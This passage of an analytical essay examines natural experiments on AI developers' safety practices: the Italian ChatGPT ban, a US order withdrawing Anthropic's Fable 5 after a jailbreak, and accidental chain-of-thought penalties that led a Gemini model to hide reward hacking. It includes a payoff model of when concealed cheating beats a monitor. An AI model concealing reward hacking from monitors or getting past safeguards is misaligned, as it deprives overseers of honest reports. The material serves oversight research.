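Researchers might learn more from a change to an existing threshold. The Commission can raise the EU's threshold without new legislation, though in April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that it had not committed to doing so. If it raised the threshold to 10^26, developers would no longer have extra duties for models between the old and new thresholds, but would still have them for larger models. A researcher could then check whether developers stopped testing the smaller models or reporting incidents with them. A company with models in both groups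 might keep one policy for all of them, but this time that would be informative, because it would show that the company no longer needed a legal requirement to keep testing and reporting on the smaller ones.

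## Sudden government bans on one company's model

Developers knew about the laws in Europe and California months before they took effect, so they could adapt early. When a government bans a model without warning, a researcher can compare the days just before the ban with the days just after and be fairly confident that nobody had adjusted in advance.

In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for four weeks. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its model Fable 5 three days after release. Economists have studied the Italian ban closely and learned a fair amount about ChatGPT's users but very little about OpenAI.

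### Three studies of the Italian ban

The Italian authority announced the ban on Friday 31 March 2023. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. OpenAI disabled access for users in Italy and restored it on 28 April after responding to the authority's concerns.

GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, keeps a public, time-stamped record of its users' activity. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used this record to compare 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. They estimated by difference-in-differences that the Italian users' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered.

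In that figure, "output" means only the chance that a user published a release (a packaged version of a program for others to install) on a given day, and it covers only users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. These users published releases on about 2.4% of days. The estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error from roughly a tenth to nine-tenths of the usual rate. Their total activity didn't change significantly, nor did two broader measures of their coding, and users who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any of the four measures. Only one of the eight tests was therefore significant. If the ban had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 34% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level.

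Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that programmers lost time looking for ways around the ban. Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day after the ban. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by just under 10% over the week.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which did not reproduce the halving. It found no significant overall effect on output, although Italian users became about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a bug report or task) on a given day. Less experienced users, defined as those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days after the ban.

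Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed users for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. They found that productivity fell by 6.4% over the whole ban, or 8.7% in its first week alone.

| Study | Users | Compared with | Period of the ban | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | over 8,000 | Austria, France | 2 working days | published a release that day | −50%, affiliated users only |
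| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days | did any productive work that day | +3%, not significant |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 4 weeks | number of contributions per week | −6.4% |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different outcomes. If a programmer made ten changes in a day instead of twelve, a count of contributions would fall by 17%, but the 2024 measure wouldn't change because the programmer would still be active. A release usually comes at the end of a piece of work, so a two-day disruption could postpone many releases without much reducing the amount of work done.

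The estimated effect also depends on the period measured. The first study found no significant effect after the second working day, so averaging over the whole ban would have given a much smaller estimate. Bonabi and colleagues' weekly estimates show falls of about 8% in the first week and 7% in the fourth, with smaller, statistically insignificant falls in between.

None of this easily explains why the studies disagree about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that productivity fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users, and suggest these users had come to rely on ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing beginners down. Their group of less experienced users covers about half the sample, and they followed it for only four days of the ban, so both findings could be correct. Finding out would take a reanalysis with the same definitions.

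The two teams also disagree about what Italians could switch to. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, whereas Bonabi and colleagues write that both launched in Europe after the ban. Both teams agree that programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant.

### Many users, one country and one developer

These estimates are less precise than they look, because their standard errors treat each of tens of thousands of users as a separate unit. The ban affected every Italian user at once, as would anything else specific to Italy in those weeks. Each study has one treated country and two or three untreated ones, so a permutation test across countries couldn't give a p-value below 1/4.

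To check their result, Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their analysis as if the ban had begun a week earlier, and again for the week before Easter 2022, and found no comparable effects. The weekly figures from Bonabi and colleagues allow a similar check. Italian productivity relative to France and Portugal was lower in three of the four ban weeks than in any of the twelve weeks without a ban. This is decent evidence that losing ChatGPT hurt Italian programmers' productivity, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

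A regulator can't use the same studies to determine how the ban affected OpenAI. The studies measure how much code people wrote, and adding more Italian programmers would still leave only one AI developer in the sample.

The ban was close to a natural experiment for users, because Italian programmers lost ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to how much code they were writing. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's privacy practices, because the authority chose the company for handling personal data in ways it thought were bad. If those practices improved afterwards, the ban is still a plausible cause.

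### The order against Fable 5

The American case involves a single company, Anthropic, from the start. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. It released Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | |
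| 12 June | receives the order and suspends both models for everyone | |
| 26 June | gets approval to restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations | starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | announces that the government has lifted the order | |
| 1 July | restores Fable 5 worldwide | |
| 9 July | | releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. It cited national security but gave no specific details. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

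Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller explanation. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit.

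Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and set up a programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly records an agreement to look for security risks proactively and to notify the government of malicious activity. The department lifted the order after reviewing its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

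An Italian-style study needs a group of users who keep the model, and after the Fable 5 order there was none. As written, the order would have been ideal for such a study, because American users would have kept the model while foreigners lost it. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. Its other models stayed available throughout, so any effect on users would probably have been smaller too.

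### Whether OpenAI counts as treated

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI gave only a small group of partners access to its GPT-5.6 models, the most capable of which is Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked for this, and that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the models, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that the administration had then given OpenAI its approval. A White House official denied this, saying no permission was required and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies." OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

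Counting OpenAI as a second treated company among the nine lowers the smallest possible p-value from 1/9 to 1/36. But a legal order to withdraw a model already on sale is quite different from a request to delay a wider launch, so the two would count as the same treatment only under a loose definition, such as "the government intervened in a release."

Even the length of OpenAI's delay is uncertain. It was 13 days if the company would otherwise have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, and shorter if it had planned a gradual launch anyway.

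OpenAI also described stronger safeguards, including more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) of automated search for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. Some of this work probably came before the government's order against Anthropic and so wasn't caused by it. The order was only two weeks old on 26 June, when OpenAI said it had already spent "multiple weeks" testing and hardening its system.

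### Building a comparison from several others

Synthetic control is the standard method for a single treated unit. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, used it to study a large tobacco control programme that California adopted in 1988. No other state closely resembles California, so they compared it with a weighted average of several states.

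Suppose that before the programme Californians each bought 110 packs of cigarettes a year, while people in a second state bought 80 and people in a third bought 130. Giving the second state a weight of 0.4 and the third a weight of 0.6 produces an average of 110, the same as California's. If purchases in those two states later fall to 70 and 110 packs, the same weights give 94, which is the estimate of what Californians would have bought without the programme. If Californians actually buy 70, the programme is estimated to have reduced purchases by 24 packs per person a year.

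In general, if the treated unit is number 1 and the others run from 2 to J + 1, the estimated effect at time t is

Y₁ₜ − (w₂Y₂ₜ + w₃Y₃ₜ + … + w_{J+1}Y_{J+1,t})

Y is the outcome, and the weights w can't be negative and must add up to 1. A computer chooses the weights so that the weighted average matches the treated unit as closely as possible before the event, on the outcome and other characteristics that predict it. It uses only data from before the event, so a researcher can fix the weights before seeing the result.

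The match has to hold over many periods. Difference-in-differences can remove hidden differences between states only if their influence stays constant over time. Synthetic control allows that influence to change, because a mix of states that tracks California through years of rises and falls probably shares the causes of those changes. With enough states to choose from, some mix may match California over two or three periods by luck, so a match that short is weak evidence of shared causes.

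Abadie and colleagues estimated that by 2000 California's programme had reduced annual cigarette sales by about 26 packs per person. To judge whether chance could explain this, they ran placebo tests, treating each of the 38 comparison states as if it had adopted the programme in 1988. For each one, they built a synthetic version from other states and measured the gap between the two after that date.

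Some states are hard to match even before 1988, so a large gap afterward means little for them. One way to allow for this is to divide each state's squared gap after the event by its squared gap before. California had the highest ratio of the 39 states, which gives a p-value of 1/39, or 2.6%. This is the permutation test again, with each state labeled "treated" in turn.

The Italian ban suits this method reasonably well. Kreitmeir and Raschky applied a variant of it to data from 25 European countries to estimate the rise in VPN searches. Placebo runs on 25 countries could give a p-value as low as 4%, though Kreitmeir and Raschky used a different procedure to measure uncertainty.

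### A synthetic Anthropic

The eight other companies in the AI Safety Index could serve as comparisons for the Fable 5 order. The smallest p-value a placebo test could then produce is 1/9, as in any other permutation test that compares one company with eight others.

Hagemann's *Inference with a Single Treated Cluster* (2020) offers a test that needs fewer comparisons. It takes the gap between the treated unit and the average of the others, then shrinks it by a factor chosen in advance based on how much noisier the treated unit might be than the rest. The effect counts as significant only if the shrunken gap is still larger than that of every untreated unit. The test assumes that the units are independent and that each has enough observations for its average to roughly follow a bell curve. It needs at least ten untreated units for a 10% significance level and fifteen for 5%. Adding Amazon,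 Microsoft and Moonshot AI to the comparison would bring the number of untreated units to eleven, which is enough for a test at the 10% level but not at 5%.

Finding suitable weights would also be difficult. The July 2026 AI Safety Index covered evidence up to 3 June, nine days before the order. Anthropic scored 2.66 and the next-highest company, OpenAI, scored 2.28. Since the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, no mix of the other eight companies can score above 2.28. The same problem would arise with any outcome on which Anthropic was the best or worst of the nine. Abadie and colleagues advise against using the method when the match is poor. A researcher could match companies on changes in their scores instead of levels, but that requires a long series of scores from before the order, and Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis didn't launch their trackers until months after it.

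The suspension of Fable 5 also lasted less than three weeks, so a monthly measure would contain one or two readings from that period. Incident counts would be particularly misleading, since rivals may have had more incidents simply because Anthropic's customers moved to their models. Any effects of the lasting changes, such as the new classifier, would have to show up after 1 July, and by then OpenAI was dealing with the government too.

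### Why the government chose Anthropic

Even a p-value of 1/9 would be too low unless the government had been equally likely to pick any of the nine companies. It wasn't, because the order concerned a reported jailbreak of a highly capable model. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards. A similar jailbreak of a much weaker model would hardly have alarmed anyone. OpenAI likewise called GPT-5.6 Sol its most capable model for cybersecurity, and the Center for AI Safety says similar concerns reportedly prompted the government's request.

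Capability is therefore a confounder, because it makes intervention more likely and also affects how much effort a company puts into its safeguards. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the launch, when no order existed. If a later test showed that Anthropic and OpenAI had improved more than the other seven companies, the government's intervention might be the cause, but two companies with unusually dangerous models would probably have worked harder on safeguards anyway.

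Another problem is that the order followed the discovery of a specific weakness. Developers usually patch weaknesses they learn of, so comparing the safeguards before and after the order would credit the government with repairs that Anthropic might have made anyway. The new classifier may be a partial exception. Anthropic considered the Amazon jailbreak minor and thought it exposed only routine defensive work, so without the order it might well have accepted the risk and spared its users the extra false alarms. But that inference relies on Anthropic's own account of its reasons, and the company had an interest in playing down the jailbreak.

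The government may also have had reasons specific to Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery," according to the law firm Steptoe. If hostility to the company played a part, the order was less closely tied to the model's capabilities. It would still be a poor natural experiment, because the political dispute itself may change how the company behaves.

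### Rivals were affected too

Synthetic control assumes that the event doesn't affect the comparison units. In California's case, for example, Abadie and colleagues left out states with large tobacco programmes of their own.

By that standard, OpenAI can't serve as a comparison for Anthropic, because the government limited its next release as well. Google may not be a suitable comparison either. After the order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and it later published its current thinking for comment. If Google adopts the scale and starts fixing jailbreaks faster, comparing the two companies will understate the order's effect on Anthropic, because the order will have improved Google too.

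The other developers could also read about the order, and any with a powerful model nearly ready had reason to test it more carefully. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* notes that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 became available on the same day as GPT-5.6, but the release date doesn't show whether Meta changed anything in response to the order.

Leaving out OpenAI and Google raises the smallest possible p-value from 1/9 to 1/7, or 14%. The six remaining companies are Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. They are the least likely to have been affected by the order, but they all scored less than half as high as Anthropic on the AI Safety Index.

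## An accidental change in training at Google

The US government acted against Anthropic because of what Anthropic's model could do. A mistake in a developer's own training code may be closer to random assignment than a government order, because nobody chose the affected model for its behaviour. Google described such a mistake in October 2026.

Developers train their models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader (often another AI model) scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Before answering, the model writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought), which developers monitor for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the reasoning itself, so the model could lose reward for what it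 wrote about a shortcut.

### What Google measured

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google went back to a small training run that wasn't part of any production model and compared the model's behaviour at the start and end of training.

| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms | down 61% |
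| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks the model didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% is a fall in vocabulary, and openly discussed hacks may have fallen by much less. Suppose the model made 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent and 89 open. If the number of hacks grew by 26%, as the suspicious features did, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. Open hacks would have fallen by only about 10%, while silent ones would have roughly quadrupled. If Google counted a hack as silent whenever the usual terms were missing, the model may have described some of the 46 in other words, and a monitor that reads for meaning might still catch those.

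Google also looked at a comparable run in which it had hidden the reasoning. Hacking-related language stayed roughly constant in that run, so the fall in the first run probably wasn't a general effect of training. The comparison doesn't establish that the penalty caused the 26% rise, since reinforcement learning can make hacking more common whenever hacks earn reward.

### Why a penalty can hide cheating

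Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, uses a simple model to work out when a penalty stops cheating and when it only hides it. A successful cheat earns a reward of 1. Cheating costs k, and concealing it costs a further c. A monitor catches open cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with a lower probability d_K, and a cheat that it catches earns nothing. The average payoffs are

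open cheating: 1 − d_O − k

concealed cheating: 1 − d_K − c − k

Concealment is therefore the better option whenever d_O − d_K > c, meaning that the drop in the risk of getting caught exceeds the disadvantage of hiding.

Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, and both costs are 0.05. Open cheating then yields 0.05 and concealed cheating yields 0.60. On a task that the model can't solve honestly, giving up yields 0, so training favours concealed cheating. If the model cheated on every such task both before and after the penalty, but switched from open to concealed cheating, the share of attempts flagged would fall from 90% to 30%. Giving up would become the better option only if the monitor caught more than 90% of concealed cheating.

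The penalty can still restore honest work on tasks the model is confident it can solve. Hochberg also finds that removing the reward for all cheating, for instance by fixing the flaw that allows it, doesn't favour concealment. Rewarding the model for honestly reporting that a task is impossible can also help.

Google's figures fit this account, though Hochberg's model, with four possible actions and fixed payoffs, is a big simplification. In that model, concealed cheating starts out rare and takes time to overtake open cheating. Silent hacks were still a minority at the end of Google's run, so a longer run might have produced more of them. Google could detect the change only because it checked the solutions as well as the reasoning. Hochberg recommends a similar check, using a second monitor that the developer never uses in training. If the training monitor's flags fall much faster than the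 second monitor's, the AI model is probably hiding its cheating, provided the developer knows how accurate both monitors are.

### What the accident adds, and what it doesn't

An accidental change avoids two problems that would have arisen if Google had deliberately penalised the reasoning of models that seemed to cheat a lot. Those models would have differed from the others from the start, and models picked when they look worst tend to look better later by chance alone.

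But Google chose which run to analyse afterwards, and may have favoured one with a striking result because it makes a better illustration. The comparison run came after Google had hidden the reasoning, so the tasks, the code or the starting model may also have changed, and outsiders have to trust Google's judgement that the two runs were comparable. Mistakes aren't random either, since engineers careless enough to expose the reasoning in a training task may also have made the task easier to cheat on.

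All the run's transcripts came from one model in one training process, so they count as one observation of the penalty's effect. With one affected run and one unaffected run, there are only two ways to assign the "affected" label, so a permutation test can't give a p-value below 50%. The case for an effect rests on the size of the change, the plausible mechanism and evidence from elsewhere.

Google could get much stronger evidence by repeating the change on purpose. If it randomly chose four of eight small runs to receive the penalty, the smallest possible p-value would be 1.4%, as with Fisher's eight cups of tea. The experiment would have 80% power to detect a difference of about 2.4 standard deviations. These are standard deviations between repeats of the same recipe, which should be much more alike than companies are. If the silent share typically varied by five percentage points between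 repeats, eight runs could detect an effect of 12 points, about half the 25-point rise in Google's run.

### Similar accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has made similar mistakes more than once, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought.) One error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward calculation in about 8% of training episodes, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, also covers exposed reasoning, along with a production run in which Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behaviour.

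These accidents don't replicate Google's result, because nobody has established what effect they had. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models write down less of their thinking than OpenAI's, but attributes this mainly to other features of Anthropic's training.

The 8% error might still allow a useful comparison, because it affected only operating a computer's graphical interface, office work and some science and mathematics tasks. A reader of Redwood's post wondered whether the model's control over its reasoning differs between those areas and programming. But a habit learned on office tasks may spread to programming, and the areas also differ in other ways. A researcher would want to check whether a model trained without the error had the same gap.

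OpenAI built a system to detect graders with access to the reasoning, scanned its past runs, and found an accident of its own. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI had used the affected grader in 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores. OpenAI's monitorability score, which measures how well the reasoning reveals what a model is doing, stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. A rerun is about as close as anyone can get to observing the counterfactual, but OpenAI didn't do one for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

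Redwood Research mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion, but notes that the score could miss a narrow effect. If a model mentioned power-seeking goals in one in a thousand affected attempts and then learned not to mention them, the score would barely change. Redwood estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the mistake suppressed something that worrying.

The strength of the training pressure may explain why Google found an effect and OpenAI didn't. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, whereas OpenAI's grader merely had access to the reasoning, and only in a small share of attempts. OpenAI also ran controlled experiments, nearly all with more affected samples than its released models had, and found no change in the properties of the reasoning it tested. But a deliberate OpenAI experiment, published in March 2025, found that models can learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving when their reasoning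 is strongly and directly supervised. Strong penalties have therefore led to concealment at two companies. Training pressure is a plausible explanation for the different results, but it was proposed after they were known and rests on very few cases.

### Which accidents developers publish

OpenAI disclosed an accident that had no detectable effect, so developers don't disclose only accidents with dramatic effects. But neither company had to report harm to a product, because Google found its effect in a small run that no customer used, and OpenAI's mistake appeared harmless even though it reached released models. The most awkward result to publish would be proof that a mistake had damaged a model already on sale, and none of these disclosures includes such proof. Anthropic came closest when it admitted that it had exposed the reasoning of released models.

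Outside review helps somewhat. Redwood Research saw OpenAI's draft early, and OpenAI added answers to its most important questions. Even so, Redwood calls the post "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who assumes OpenAI reported its evidence selectively.

A company that has disclosed no accidents may not have looked for any. In its earlier post on Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of training, but OpenAI later found that it hadn't. An automatic scan like OpenAI's is useful for research because it finds mistakes whether or not they changed the model's behaviour. Hochberg proposes that developers report to an independent body their incidents, the fixes they applied and independent checks of the results. If developers had to register each accident before analysing its effect, they couldn't leave out the ones with inconvenient results.

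### Carrying a result to another developer

A result from Google is more likely to hold at OpenAI if the conditions that produced it are present there too. Hochberg's inequality suggests measuring how much concealment lowers the chance of detection and how much it hinders the model. The hindrance may well differ between companies. Cheng notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so concealment could hinder them less. The same penalty might then lead to more hidden cheating at Google.

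The role of reinforcement learning may also differ between developers. In *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's safety researchers traced most of Gemini's safety properties to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, rather than to reinforcement learning. They decline to extend the finding to other companies' models. The same change could have a much larger or smaller effect at a developer whose models acquire their safety properties at a different stage.

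Companies also need a common measure, since a count of Google's hacking terms can't be compared with OpenAI's monitorability score. OpenAI has released data and code from its monitorability tests so that other developers can report the same scores, although some of the tests rely on private or restricted data. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning setups. Such measurements could help a developer judge whether its training pushes a model towards concealment as strongly as Google's did.

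### Practices that one company can vary

A developer can experiment with anything it can apply to some models, users or tests and not others. It can train copies of a small model with different penalties, or switch a filter on for a random half of its users where the possible harm is mild. To compare test procedures, it could plant known flaws in copies of a model, randomly assign the copies to different procedures and count how many flaws each procedure finds. Fifty-two short training runs are enough to detect a large effect. They might be expensive, but a large company can do them, whereas there will never be 52 frontier developers to compare.

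It is much harder to experiment with a company's board structure, its whistleblower rules or who has the power to stop a release, because these usually apply to the whole company. A company could in principle let its safety team decide on some releases and its chief executive on others. But it makes only a few major releases a year, and staff who know that the safety team will decide on the next model may prepare it differently.

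Experiments can answer only some questions about how a company looks for training mistakes. Engineers can plant errors in training tasks and measure how many a detection system catches. Redwood Research estimates that a few hours of work would have revealed Anthropic's 8% error, and that a couple of person-weeks would have produced a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training. But an experiment with planted errors can't determine which kind of board or management would make a company do that work, so a researcher has to compare companies to find out.

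## Two companies that diverged: Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI look like a promising pair for a two-company comparison. Both received a D in the winter 2025 AI Safety Index. In July 2026, Meta received a D-plus and xAI an F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had moved from sixth place to fourth and xAI from fourth to seventh. If Meta did something in those months that xAI didn't, other companies might want to copy it.

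Social scientists call this a comparative case study. They closely examine a few cases, chosen so that the differences between them might reveal a cause.

### Mill's two methods

The logic goes back to John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843). Mill's method of difference compares a case where the outcome occurs with one where it doesn't, when the two are otherwise alike in every respect but one. Suppose two people eat the same dinner, except that one also has oysters, and only that person falls ill. The oysters are the cause, or at least a necessary part of it. The method of agreement compares cases that share the outcome and little else. If five people fall ill after five different dinners, and oysters were the only dish they all ate, the oysters are the suspected cause.

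The method of difference compares the most similar cases available, because nothing that two companies share can by itself explain why they diverged. Meta and xAI are both American and both published their first framework in February 2025, so neither fact explains their divergence. In this respect the pair improves on the full index, where nobody can separate the effect of a framework from that of American ownership.

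The method of agreement is less useful here. Meta was the only company whose score rose, so there is no second improver to compare it with. The three companies whose scores fell most were DeepSeek, xAI and Z.ai. They differ in nationality and in whether they have a framework, but none described outside testing of its flagship model before release. Mill's method would point to the missing tests as the cause, but the three also have other things in common, such as a winter score just above 1.

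### What the ranks leave out

According to the Future of Life Institute, the companies in fourth to eighth place in the winter ranking were nearly tied, with scores between 1.17 and 0.98, and xAI was only 0.07 points ahead of Meta. Meta would have come fourth in July 2026 even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because the next company, Z.ai, had dropped to 0.88.

The grades for each domain are more informative. Each cell gives the winter grade and then the July one.

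| Domain | Meta | xAI | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D, D+ | D, D− | D+, F | D, F | D, F |
| Current Harms | D+, D− | F, F | D, C− | D+, D− | D+, C− |
| Safety Frameworks | D+, C− | D+, D | D−, D− | F, F | F, D− |
| Existential Safety | F, F | F, F | F, F | F, F | F, F |
| Governance & Accountability | D, D+ | D, F | D, F | D, F | D+, D− |
| Information Sharing | D−, D+ | C, D | C−, D | C−, D− | D+, D |
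| Overall score | 1.10, 1.32 | 1.17, 0.65 | 1.12, 0.88 | 1.02, 0.47 | 0.98, 0.87 |

xAI's fall of 0.52 points looks less remarkable here. DeepSeek fell by 0.55, and the three Chinese companies fell by 0.30 on average. All four companies got lower grades for governance and for information sharing. More than half of xAI's fall might therefore have a cause that it shares with other low-scoring companies, such as stricter reviewers. Someone who looked only at Meta and xAI would search for the whole explanation inside xAI. The odder fact is that Meta didn't fall with the rest.

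The comparison is also biased if the researcher chose this pair because it diverged. The eight companies in both editions form 28 pairs, and only one of them, Meta and DeepSeek, moved further relative to each other than Meta and xAI did. The most extreme of 28 pairs will usually look striking, even if the scores moved at random.

### What Meta and xAI have in common

A paired comparison has an advantage over a ranking in that it forces the researcher to write down everything that might matter.

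| Feature | Meta | xAI | Alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and control | American, controlled by founder Mark Zuckerberg | American, controlled by founder Elon Musk | yes |
| Social network that supplies training data | Facebook and Instagram | X | yes |
| Military work | supplies US defence agencies | supplies US defence agencies | yes |
| First safety framework | February 2025 | February 2025, as a draft | yes |
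| Ownership | unchanged | SpaceX bought it in February 2026 | no |
| Leadership | new heads of AI from mid-2025 | several co-founders left in early 2026 | no |
| Safety staff | reviewers say it has started to engage with frontier risks | reviewers see no evidence of a meaningful safety team | no |
| Framework revision between the two editions | April 2026: 57 commitments added, 13 strengthened, 11 weakened or dropped; changelog | December 2025: 5 added, 3 strengthened, 1 weakened or dropped; no account | no |
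| EU code of practice | refused to sign in July 2025 | signed only the safety and security chapter | no |
| Outside testing of the flagship model | by several firms, including Apollo Research and Irregular | none described in its model card | no |
| Flagship model's weights | open (Llama 4), then closed (Muse Spark) | closed | no |
| Institute's survey | didn't answer, then answered | answered, then didn't | no |
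| Incidents | $375 million in penalties after a jury verdict on child safety | Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks | no |

The rows on military work, testing, incidents and the survey draw on the evidence that the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers, and the counts of commitments come from Zhu. xAI revised its framework again on 30 June 2026, and this time 24 of the 44 material changes weakened, dropped or moved a commitment. The reviewers' evidence only covered the period up to 3 June, so that revision can't have lowered the July score.

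Some popular explanations for the fall in xAI's score also apply to Meta, whose score didn't fall. Both companies have a founder with firm control, military contracts and a social network, so none of these can be enough to make a company's score fall.

### The signatory fell

The most useful difference in the table is how the two companies responded to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, because it is the opposite of what one would expect. The code is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter commits signatories to assess and reduce severe risks. In July 2025 xAI signed that chapter and rejected the rest, while Meta publicly refused to sign any part of the code. In December the Future of Life Institute was still urging Meta to sign.

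A cause is sufficient if the outcome always follows it, and necessary if the outcome never happens without it. xAI signed and its score then fell, so signing isn't sufficient for improvement. If Meta still hadn't signed by June 2026, signing isn't necessary either. A ranking alone wouldn't have supported either conclusion.

These conclusions are narrower than they sound. xAI signed about three months before the winter edition's evidence closed, so its score of 1.17 already included any quick benefit. The code might also have kept xAI's score from falling further. Signing itself counts towards the grade, as one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so it presumably raised xAI's score slightly in both editions.

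### Lieberson's objection

The sociologist Stanley Lieberson argued in *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991) that Mill's methods work in small comparisons only under conditions that social life rarely meets. Causes have to be deterministic, meaning that the same cause always has the same effect. There can be only one cause, and its effect can't depend on other factors. The researcher also has to measure everything without error.

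Lieberson used car accidents to illustrate the problem. Drunk driving causes crashes, but many drunk drivers get home safely and some sober ones crash. A researcher who saw only one drunk driver who got home safely and one sober driver who crashed could easily conclude that alcohol is harmless.

The same could be true of the EU code. Suppose signing raises a company's chance of improving from 30% to 60%. In a pair with one signatory, there would still be a 12% chance (0.3 × 0.4) that only the non-signatory improved. If signing had no effect and each company had a 45% chance of improving, the chance of that result would be about 25% (0.45 × 0.55). The result therefore favours "no effect" over this fairly large benefit by about two to one, which is only weak evidence against the benefit.

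The assumption of a single cause fails just as badly. The table lists nine differences, or eight without the code. Any one or any combination of those eight could explain the divergence, which makes 2⁸ − 1 = 255 possible explanations for two companies. If causes can depend on each other, the code must be counted again, since signing it might help only a company with enough safety staff to carry out what it signed, and the number rises to 2⁹ − 1 = 511.

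Some differences are also consequences of others. New leaders may have decided to revise Meta's framework, hire outside testers and answer the survey. If so, these three differences are steps in one process, and it is a mistake to treat them as competing explanations. The table doesn't show whether this happened or whether Meta's lawyers revised the framework because of new laws and the survey response was a coincidence.

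### How much of the change is in the grading

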